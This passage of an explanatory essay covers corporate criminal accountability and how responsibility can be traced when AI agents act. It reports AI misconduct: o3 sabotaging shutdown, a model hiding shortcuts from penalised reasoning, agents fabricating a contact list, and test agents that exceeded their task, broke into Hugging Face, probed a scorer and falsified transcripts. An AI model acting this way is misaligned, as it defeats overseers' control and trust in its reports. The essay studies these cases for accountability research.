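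The Justice Department's reason for settling is that a conviction can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Its manual, quoted in Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, tells prosecutors to consider "disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees". The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron. Andersen's conviction in 2002 finished off a firm with about 28,000 American employees, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later. The railway lost in 1909 when it argued that punishing it would hurt innocent shareholders, but that harm later became a reason for leniency.

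Garrett counted 306 of these agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 104 of these cases, or 34%. The 414 people they charged included 26 chief executives and 28 chief financial officers, but most were middle managers. Of the 308 who pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, 128 went to jail. Charges against another 52 collapsed before trial.

Sometimes there may be no guilty employee to charge, because in a complex organisation nobody may have had the intention that a crime requires. Garrett thinks that for some regulatory offences it makes sense to punish only the company. Garrett also opposes replacing corporate cases with individual ones, because usually only the company can compensate the victims and change how it works. But it is hard to believe that a lack of guilty employees explains two-thirds of the agreements, when the companies had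 admitted to crimes that the law says some employee must have committed. General Motors got a deferred prosecution agreement in 2015 after concealing a defect for years. Garrett (2016), in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*, notes that more than a hundred people died because of the concealment and that prosecutors charged no employee.

Prosecutors also rely on the company to tell them who did what. Its lawyers run the internal investigation and its executives negotiate the settlement, so they could blame somebody junior. In 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, announced that companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they identified everyone involved. She didn't want them to hand over "the vice president in charge of going to jail". But prosecutors who depend on the company's investigation can't easily tell whether it has named everyone. Later administrations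 rescinded and then restored the policy, and by 2023 Garrett had seen no sharp change in results.

After hundreds of American savings banks collapsed in the 1980s, Charles Keating, who had controlled one of the largest, spent four and a half years in prison. After the 2008 financial crisis, only one senior Wall Street banker, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, went to prison over conduct connected with it. Woll (2021) argues that the public wanted punishment as much as before, but such cases had become harder to win. An early case supports this explanation, as a jury in 2009 acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers whose private emails had expressed doubts about investments they were praising to clients. The federal judge Jed Rakoff instead blames prosecutors for investigating hastily and settling with companies on easy terms.

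Individuals face charges more often when the convicted company is small. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that 110 organisations were sentenced for federal crimes in the 2025 fiscal year, and that prosecutors had separately indicted at least one related person in 62% of the cases. These figures leave out deferred and non-prosecution agreements. Two-thirds of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees and only 7% were publicly traded, whereas well over half of the companies in Garrett's study were public. Size probably explains much of the gap between 62% and 34%, because in a firm of twenty people the owner often gave the order and everyone there knows it.

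Corporate prosecutions have also become rarer. Common Dreams' *Uptick in Biden DOJ's Corporate Prosecutions Is Encouraging but Insufficient* (2024), a news item on a Public Citizen report, puts the total at 304 in 2000. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 80 in 2024, before a partial recovery to 110. Evidence for 2025 is mixed. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* reports 74 settlements, guilty pleas and formal decisions not to prosecute, down from 104 in 2024. But Reuters' *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section year in review* (2026) found that many of the Fraud Section's figures were close to their historical highs.

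Justice Department officials have said they are concentrating on employees rather than companies. Common Dreams (2026), a campaigning outlet relaying *Wall Street Journal* reporting, lists three cases that fit poorly with that claim. Prosecutors suspected managers or executives at Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, but charged neither the companies nor any individual.

### Deterrence without prison

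Some legal scholars think that counting prosecutions is the wrong test. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and it can train, watch and dismiss its staff more cheaply than any prosecutor could. Vikramaditya Khanna argued in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (1996) that civil lawsuits can achieve most of what corporate prosecutions do, at lower cost. Insurers can add pressure by charging careless firms more, and customers and lenders can go elsewhere.

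There is good evidence that companies lose reputation when they defraud investors. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for false accounts. They estimated that damage to reputation cost these companies more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined. But when Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined environmental violations in 2005, they found that the companies' losses in value were about equal to the legal penalties. Reputation mostly protects the people a company needs to do business with. A lender who has seen false accounts from a company has reason to doubt the next set, but a customer may never hear that the company polluted a river two states away.

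Insurance has been weaker than the theory suggests. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy liability insurance for directors and officers, and reported in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered. Liability also can't deter a company that has nothing to lose. In 2025 courts reduced the fines of 23 of the 110 organisations in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's data because those organisations could not pay in full. Limited liability means the owners don't normally have to make up the difference.

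The best evidence that managers face penalties besides prison comes from another study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008). They followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false accounts. Only 28% faced criminal charges, but 93% had lost their jobs by the time enforcement ended.

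## Identifying who acted when the staff are AI agents

Each manager who lost their job over false accounts was a single person whose name, memories and career history stayed with them. A regulator could ask who had approved the figures in March, find that person in November, and expect them to remember doing it and to mind being dismissed. Weber's fixed offices depend on the same facts about people. One official holds each post at a time and can still answer questions after leaving it.

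An AI agent has no such natural boundary. It consists of a model, which does the planning, and software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, each with its own instructions. An agent can start sub-agents for a few minutes' work and delete them, and its owner can replace the model and keep the memory, or the reverse. Luna, for example, has changed models since it recommended dismissing the worker at Andon Market. If the worker's lawyer wanted to question the manager that made the recommendation, it wouldn't be obvious whether today's Luna was that manager or a successor with its notes.

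### Counting the actors in one house

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder's Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service built on OpenAI's GPT-7. A cluster of small agents running Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, examines the router and nearby access points, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them all. Alexa reports that the connection can improve by 60%, and the householder declines to read the technical details.

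Three months later two FBI agents come to the door. The home network has been using default passwords to get onto other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which the FBI agents say is a felony. Claude investigates and finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that also runs on AI. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent. The Qwen agents no longer exist.

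The story has five AI actors if we count by supplier: Claude, GPT-7, Qwen, Alexa and MeshBoost. There may be fewer if we count by underlying model, since Alexa already runs on a version of Claude. Counting running copies gives eighteen Claudes, Alexa, and at least one agent each from GPT-7 and MeshBoost. That makes at least 21, plus the unclaimed Claude if it wasn't one of the eighteen, and however many Qwens there were. There may be only one actor if we count by purpose, because all the agents were working towards a faster connection.

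The humans responsible are no easier to identify. The householder agreed to something without reading it, several companies supplied the models, and somebody operates MeshBoost. The culprit might also be a stranger. In one version that Arbel and colleagues consider, a user elsewhere tricks a copy of GPT-7 into hijacking home networks through "optimisation" services. That copy then starts fifteen Qwen agents, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. In that case, the agent that approved the route would be more like a deceived clerk than a burglar.

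### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to establish two kinds of identity for AI. "Thin" identity ties each action an AI takes to a human principal, much as banks check who their customers are before moving money for them. "Thick" identity picks out a stable agent with coherent goals of its own, so that penalising that agent would change what it does.

Without thin identity, a court doesn't know whose agent chose the route, so it can't ask whether somebody was careless. Better record-keeping won't fully solve this, because some people will conceal their involvement. Anyone who uses agents risks being liable for what those agents do, and so has a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

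Arbel and colleagues argue that even perfect tracing would not be enough. The principal may be dead, abroad or judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court could order. They also imagine a Walmart employee going on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Walmart. The company usually couldn't have known the plan or watched every employee closely enough to stop it, whereas the employee knew the plan and could have dropped it. They think AI agents put their owners in Walmart's position. An agent's goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and surroundings that nobody fully controls, and an owner who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

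A law that penalises agents directly has to penalise the right ones. Suppose Betty misbehaves and her identical twin Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. But suppose the twins are both content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may hand over her savings before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of a model could resemble either pair, and it may not be possible to tell which from their behaviour.

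Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence about how models treat their copies, from 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed, and Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. But the same prompt included a warning that the model would "never run again", so the models may simply have been imitating the many stories about machines that fight to survive.

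Ayres and Balkin (2024) take the opposing view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that humans are "always the real parties in interest", and that the only legal question is which humans owe which duties. They accept that today's programs lack intentions, and that this could let people escape any rule that depends on intention. They propose to presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and to hold the people who design, train and use it to a standard of reasonable care, or a stricter one where the law already requires it. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. The railway in the sugar-rebate case would therefore have gained little by letting software offer the discount.

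One approach is to divide duties according to what each party did. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the company that trained the model, the company that adapted it and the company that offers it to the public each answer for their own part, much like firms that together make a defective product. A user who publishes the false record answers for publishing it.

Other lawyers have reached similar conclusions. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that attributing an AI's conduct to someone achieves the practical results that others seek by making the AI a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, and that each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace.

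Both sides need thin identity, since the duties Ayres and Balkin propose do little if nobody can tell whose agent acted. They disagree about whether pressure on humans is enough to change what agents do. The Walmart comparison is weaker than it looks here, because Walmart can't rewrite an employee's character or try out ten thousand copies of him before hiring one. A company can do something close to that with an agent, and can also switch the agent off, so a company that has to pay for the harm has a reason and some means to prevent more of it. Making the company pay works less well when it is insolvent, or when nobody knows how to train the fault out of the agent.

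Penalising an agent only works if it has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose to ensure this with a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, whose assets a court could take. Luna has no assets, but Andon Labs has plenty and can rewrite Luna's instructions in an afternoon, so a court probably needs only thin identity for a firm like that.

### When the clerk, the checker and the auditor are copies

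Well-run organisations don't let the same person request a payment and approve it. A clerk enters the invoice, a colleague checks it, and an auditor reviews the results later. This separation of duties works because different people tend to make different mistakes, and because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. A firm can give the three jobs to three AI agents with different names and instructions, but if they all run on one model they may share its blind spots, as the AI shopkeeper and its AI boss did in Project Vend.

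Suppose a clerk, a checker and an auditor would each wrongly pass 10% of 10,000 invoices that should be refused. If their errors are independent, the clerk passes 1,000 of the invoices, the checker passes 100 of those and the auditor passes 10. If instead each bad invoice that one of them passes has a 50% chance of being passed by the next, the auditor passes 250. If their errors are identical, the checker and the auditor catch none of the 1,000 that the clerk passed.

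| How the errors are related | Passed by the clerk | Also passed by the checker | Also passed by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% chance of repeating an error | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Identical | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each agent separately is misleading. In all three rows, each agent is right 90% of the time when tested alone, so the difference between the rows appears only when the agents are tested together.

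In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that copying an agent copies its flaws. Buying the auditing agent from another supplier helps, but probably less than one would hope. They cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two models guessing among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study compared different models, and copies of one model are likely to agree more often.

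Agents also tend to defer to one another. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, four agents from several companies were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a convincing name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, even though the agents ran on different models. They spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

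Reid and colleagues recommend hiding earlier answers from each agent before it gives an opinion, and regularly checking shared facts against an outside source. The outside source probably matters more. A hundred copies of one agent may all approve the same forged invoice, but an auditor that compares payments with the bank's records and the warehouse's delivery receipts can catch an invoice for goods that never arrived. Human colleagues share blind spots too, especially if they trained at the same firm, but a firm's accountants and its auditor are different people, while AI agents in those roles may be copies of each other.

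### A claimed limit on accountability

Some researchers think that no amount of checking will solve the problem once agents are autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem about groups of humans and AI agents who influence one another's decisions. It concerns ways of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the individual members, and it requires any acceptable division to satisfy four axioms:

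1. **Attributability.** Only members whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. **Foreseeability Bound.** A member's share can't exceed the probability that the member could have given the outcome when acting.
3. **Non-Vacuity.** At least one member's share is more than trivial.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to exactly 100%.

The theorem applies when the group contains a loop, as when an AI advises a doctor and then adjusts to the doctor's response. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its result with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone's prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour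 they can't fully predict.

In a loop of *n* members, the Foreseeability Bound limits the total of the shares to *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires that total to be 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For a loop of three, this threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three members can bear at most 30%, which leaves 10% unassigned, and Attributability rules out giving it to anyone outside the loop. The contradiction doesn't depend on Non-Vacuity. More audits don't help unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

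Tibebu and Shemtaga apply this theorem to three invented organisations. A hospital scores 0.175, far below the limit of 0.67, and a trading firm scores 0.621, just below it. The theorem does not apply to the third, a government office, because its officials review the AI's work without feeding anything back in the same round of decisions. Simulations of 3,000 randomly generated groups matched the formula's predictions, which confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real firms, whose autonomy scores nobody has measured.

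It is hard to see why a real organisation should have to satisfy these axioms. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could have foreseen a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger, so the Foreseeability Bound limits his share of the responsibility to one-sixth. Completeness requires someone to bear the other five-sixths, but Attributability rules out everyone else. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case with one human and no AI, where a court would hold the man fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a fair division exists below the limit avoids such cases only by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

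An agent's autonomy also doesn't necessarily make its results unforeseeable. A manager may have no idea what a trading agent will do on a given day but know that it loses money nine days out of ten, and so can foresee a 90% chance of a loss that day.

The law has never consistently followed the Foreseeability Bound. An employer pays for an apprentice's careless work even after forbidding it. Responsibility also doesn't have to be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine as a precedent for what should happen above their limit. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't mention shares, and several actors can each owe a forum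 a full explanation of the same event.

The theorem is still useful as a warning about feedback. If an agent adjusts to its reviewer's reactions while the reviewer relies on the agent's advice, it is hard to tell afterwards who led whom. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from seeing and adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions, which is sensible whether or not one accepts the axioms.

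### Identifiers and registries

The most direct way to establish thin identity is to give agents identifiers, much as vehicles have number plates. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024, and Arbel and colleagues class the proposal as addressing thin but not thick identity.

Within a single firm, identifying who acted is mostly a matter of good administration. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and linking it to a named owner, who answers for how the agent is set up and what it does. The technology exists, but firms can still lose track of who acted if they let several agents share a login, or have one agent work for several people without recording whose request it was carrying out. An agent may also start sub-agents that keep running after the original agent is shut down.

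Firms that deal with each other must be able to check each other's identifiers. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company cryptographically sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature shows that the company vouched for the record, but the record may still be false. Payment systems already do some of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

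On the open internet, the technical standards for agent credentials are ready, but no widely trusted body issues them. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, began issuing the certificates that prove a site's identity. A commercial platform can identify the agents it hosts, but it has no reason to issue a credential to a stranger running a free model at home, and nobody can make that stranger apply for one. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept them. The usual solution is to make them expire quickly, which suits an agent that works for an hour better than one that manages a shop for three years.

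A registry lets people and other agents look an agent up, and some are also meant to record how well it has behaved. Project NANDA at MIT is building one that would show an agent's accuracy and past incidents. Such records are easy to fake if one person can register many agents and have them praise each other, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If every identifier led to a verified person, a registry could count all the praise from one owner's agents as a single opinion.

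A reliable identifier leads to an agent's owner, but the owner may not know why the agent acted as it did. A number plate similarly leads the police to a car's registered keeper without showing who was driving or whether the brakes worked. Sometimes no single agent is at fault, because the harm came from many agents each doing something reasonable. An identifier also doesn't establish thick identity, since two agents with different identifiers may have the same goals, and one agent can keep its identifier while everything behind it changes. Luna, for example, could keep the same identifier through every change of model.

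## Activity logs and written reasoning in place of the office file

If the owner of a decision cannot explain it, a regulator needs another source for the reasons. In Weber's bureaucracy that source was the office file, which let an outsider work out who had decided what, and why.

AI agents can leave a much fuller record. The software around an agent can log every action it takes, such as a search or a payment, with the time and the result. It can also keep the agent's messages to people and other agents, and its visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the case of Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker at Andon Market, an action log would show that Luna looked up its own attendance policy. Its messages would show that Andon Labs had told it to do so, and its visible reasoning would show what it wrote about the 17 late shifts before it reached a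 view.

A forum shouldn't trust action logs, messages and visible reasoning equally. Ordinary software writes the action log, usually without involving the model. A message proves only that one agent told another something, not that it was true. In the AI Village, for example, agents told one another about a contact list that never existed. Visible reasoning is the closest of the three to the reasons Weber expected behind every official act, but the model under investigation wrote it.

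### Running a decision again

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that machines could improve the record. It starts with the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. A manager who turns down a Black applicant can offer a respectable reason, which may be a lie or may be what the manager sincerely believes. Nobody can repeat the manager's decision under the same conditions with a white applicant who has the same CV.

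Researchers have had to rely on averages to detect discrimination. In 2004 Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand reported sending about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than the same CVs with Black-sounding names. This was good evidence that discrimination was common among those employers, but it couldn't show that any particular manager had discriminated.

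An investigator can test a hiring algorithm's decision by resubmitting the rejected application with only the name changed. Kleinberg and colleagues said this depends on the law requiring firms to keep the algorithm, its training data and a record of what they designed it to predict. Without such rules, they thought, discrimination might become even harder to detect than it is now.

They had in mind algorithms that turn a table of data into a score, but researchers have since run the same test on language models. Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko, in *What's in a Name?* (2024), asked models for advice about people with different names, such as how much to offer someone for a used bicycle. Results were worst overall for names common among Black women. Adding a relevant figure to the question, such as an estimate of the bicycle's value, largely removed the gap.

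In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models screen CVs. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page and an instruction to be selective. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. It is hard to imagine an experiment on human managers that could isolate the effect of one such detail.

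Re-running a working agent's decision is harder than re-running a scoring formula, which gives the same answer every time. A language model's answers vary, so an investigator has to run each version of the case many times and compare rates. Suppose an agent recommends dismissal in 60% of runs with one name and 45% with another. The name clearly affects the agent's recommendations, but nobody can tell whether it changed the outcome in the worker's actual case. The investigator also needs the same model, with the instructions and memory it had at the time, and Luna has already changed models. The method also tests only the facts that the investigator thinks to change.

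Even the rule the agent applied may be hard to find. In older business software, a rule that a manager must approve large refunds would have an owner and a history of changes. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that an employee can now type such a rule into an agent's instructions, where it has no owner, no earlier versions on file and no record of testing. They call the eventual work of finding and checking these rules "rule debt". Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how much rule debt firms have built up. But Luna lost track of its own attendance policy even though it ran only one shop.

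### Finding the agent and the step

Re-running a decision helps only if the investigator knows which one to re-run. When a team of agents fails at a task, the log may contain hundreds of steps, most of them harmless.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to measure how well language models can find the mistake that caused a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents, mostly at answering questions that required research. In each log, three human experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total. To judge whether an agent had missed something on a web page, for example, they had to visit the page. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first answers. Language models did much worse, with a best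 accuracy of 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for picking the exact step.

Methods have improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace the error back to its source. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of the year's top films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two top-ten lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included the eleventh-place film instead. At step 19, the team reported that the lists shared five films, when the correct answer was six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Across the Who&When logs, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of cases and the responsible agent in 72.3%.

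| Benchmark and method | Origin of the errors | Average steps per run in the benchmark | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | Natural | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | Natural | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (text), DeFA | Planted | 7.5 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, its authors' method | Natural | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The high scores in the third row need some caution. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro consists of 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed once an error was planted in them. The source of each failure is therefore known, but planting an error can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text systems in the benchmark that record the agents' reasoning. A simple program that read the words of each step separately, and so couldn't compare steps, found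 the planted error in 95% to 100% of the runs. DeFA uses general-purpose models not trained on the benchmark's answers, and Xu and Gao found that such models rely little on these traces. Even so, the 52.7% on natural failures is a better guide to what an investigator could expect in a real firm.

A firm's logs would also be longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures in tasks such as travel planning and software repair. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the original mistake. The best method identified the responsible role in 51.1% of cases, compared with 40.3% for always blaming the role most often at fault in that kind of task. It found the exact step in 24.1%. With stronger models, it identified up to 64.5% of the roles and 31.5% of the steps in a sample of 200 runs. The tasks differ from those in Who&When, so length may not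 fully explain the lower scores.

People find this hard as well. Pairs of trained annotators working separately on the same log in *LongRCA Bench* agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. More than a third of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much higher agreement. At least two of its three annotators chose the same error in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of programming runs, but this standard is easier to meet than agreement between a given pair.

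Some of the disagreement is about responsibility, and no log could settle it. Suppose one agent invents a figure and another, whose job is to check figures, lets it through. The rules of *LongRCA Bench* assign the fault to the agent that introduced the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. In Weber's hierarchy both would have to answer, one for the figure and the other for the supervision. A court or regulator could also hold both responsible, because unlike a benchmark it doesn't need a single correct answer.

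A firm also loses much of the evidence about a failure if it logs what its agents produced but not what it told them. Chen and colleagues compared logs of each agent's inputs and outputs with logs of the outputs alone. A model found the exact step that caused the failure in 30.3% of cases with the full logs, against 17% with only the outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases, nobody could reliably assign the fault from the outputs. Letting the model correct a suspect step and re-run the system from there raised its score only slightly further, to 33.3%.

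### Written reasons and real reasons

After their hiring experiment, Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning the models had written while screening the CVs. They already knew from re-running the decisions that race and gender had affected the results, but the reasoning contained no sign of either. The models gave the sort of neutral grounds that a careful human manager would have put in the file.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer added. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but training can make a model's written reasoning less candid, even if it was candid before.

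Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model sometimes took shortcuts, finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During training, the wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the work itself rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

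A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A milder version of the problem occurs in human offices, where officials who get into trouble for candid notes write fewer of them and talk in the corridor instead.

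The visible reasoning of recent models is also becoming harder for people to follow.

Visible reasoning can still be useful to a forum. If an agent writes that a step is outside its instructions and then takes it, that is strong evidence, much like a letter headed "private and confidential" in the sugar-rebate case. But innocent reasoning is weak evidence of an innocent decision. A forum that suspects discrimination would do better to re-run the decision with the name changed than to read the reasons. Human officials also misstate their grounds, sometimes without knowing it, so written reasoning should be compared with an ordinary office file, not a perfect one. The file did have the advantage that several people with different interests had usually written in it.

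### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was an unusually demanding test of what an outsider can learn from agents' records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and methods.

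OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 later joined the attack.

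The investigators' two main records were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each giving one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. By matching the two, they could tell which agent had started the board, which had posted working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and which had gained control of a Hugging Face server the next afternoon. They could also trace lines of command, and found that nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that led back to a single coordinating agent.

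The investigators could also explain much of why it happened, but they needed the agents' written reasoning to do so. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that would prove success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the codes the wrong way, so they looked for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway to help the others. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions could easily have concluded that they were after the answers.

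There are few human conspiracies for which anyone has had a record like this. But METR also lists what it couldn't establish:

- **Missing records.** On 6 July, before the main attack, OpenAI had replaced the service that the agents were using, which erased the messages on an earlier board. Most of the transcripts also lack some of the agent's activity. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the main board.
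- **Falsified records.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain places where an agent had made the record show something other than what really happened. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. It can't rule out others, since a better falsification would be harder to notice.
- **Unexplained events.** Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why.

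The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. That may be why the reasoning was so frank, and investigators can't rely on other agents' reasoning being as frank.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, many running to several million words or pieces of words. So the investigators handed most of the analysis to other AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, so the auditors shared a model with some of the agents under investigation. They made mistakes that nobody caught for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described a plainly malicious change to Hugging Face's code, submitted under a harmless-sounding label, without making clear that it was malicious.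 METR found no case of an analysing agent lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

METR also could not re-run the most important decisions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers after the incident. Shutting down a dangerous model was sensible, but it also removed a source of evidence about why the model had acted as it did.

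METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for the analysis. METR writes that OpenAI was forthcoming and, except where the report notes it, left out nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its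 judgment calls in drafting.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the federal board that investigates American plane crashes. The comparison is fair, because the Interstate Commerce Commission had statutory authority at Council Bluffs, whereas METR had agreed not to judge management's conduct. METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. It expects this to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California, which sued OpenAI over the attack in November, may be able to compel answers that METR could only request.

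The case was also simpler than many future ones will be, because nearly all the agents belonged to one company. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The records of such a failure would be split among several companies, and each would have a reason to show only the part that suited it.

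### When courts trust the computer

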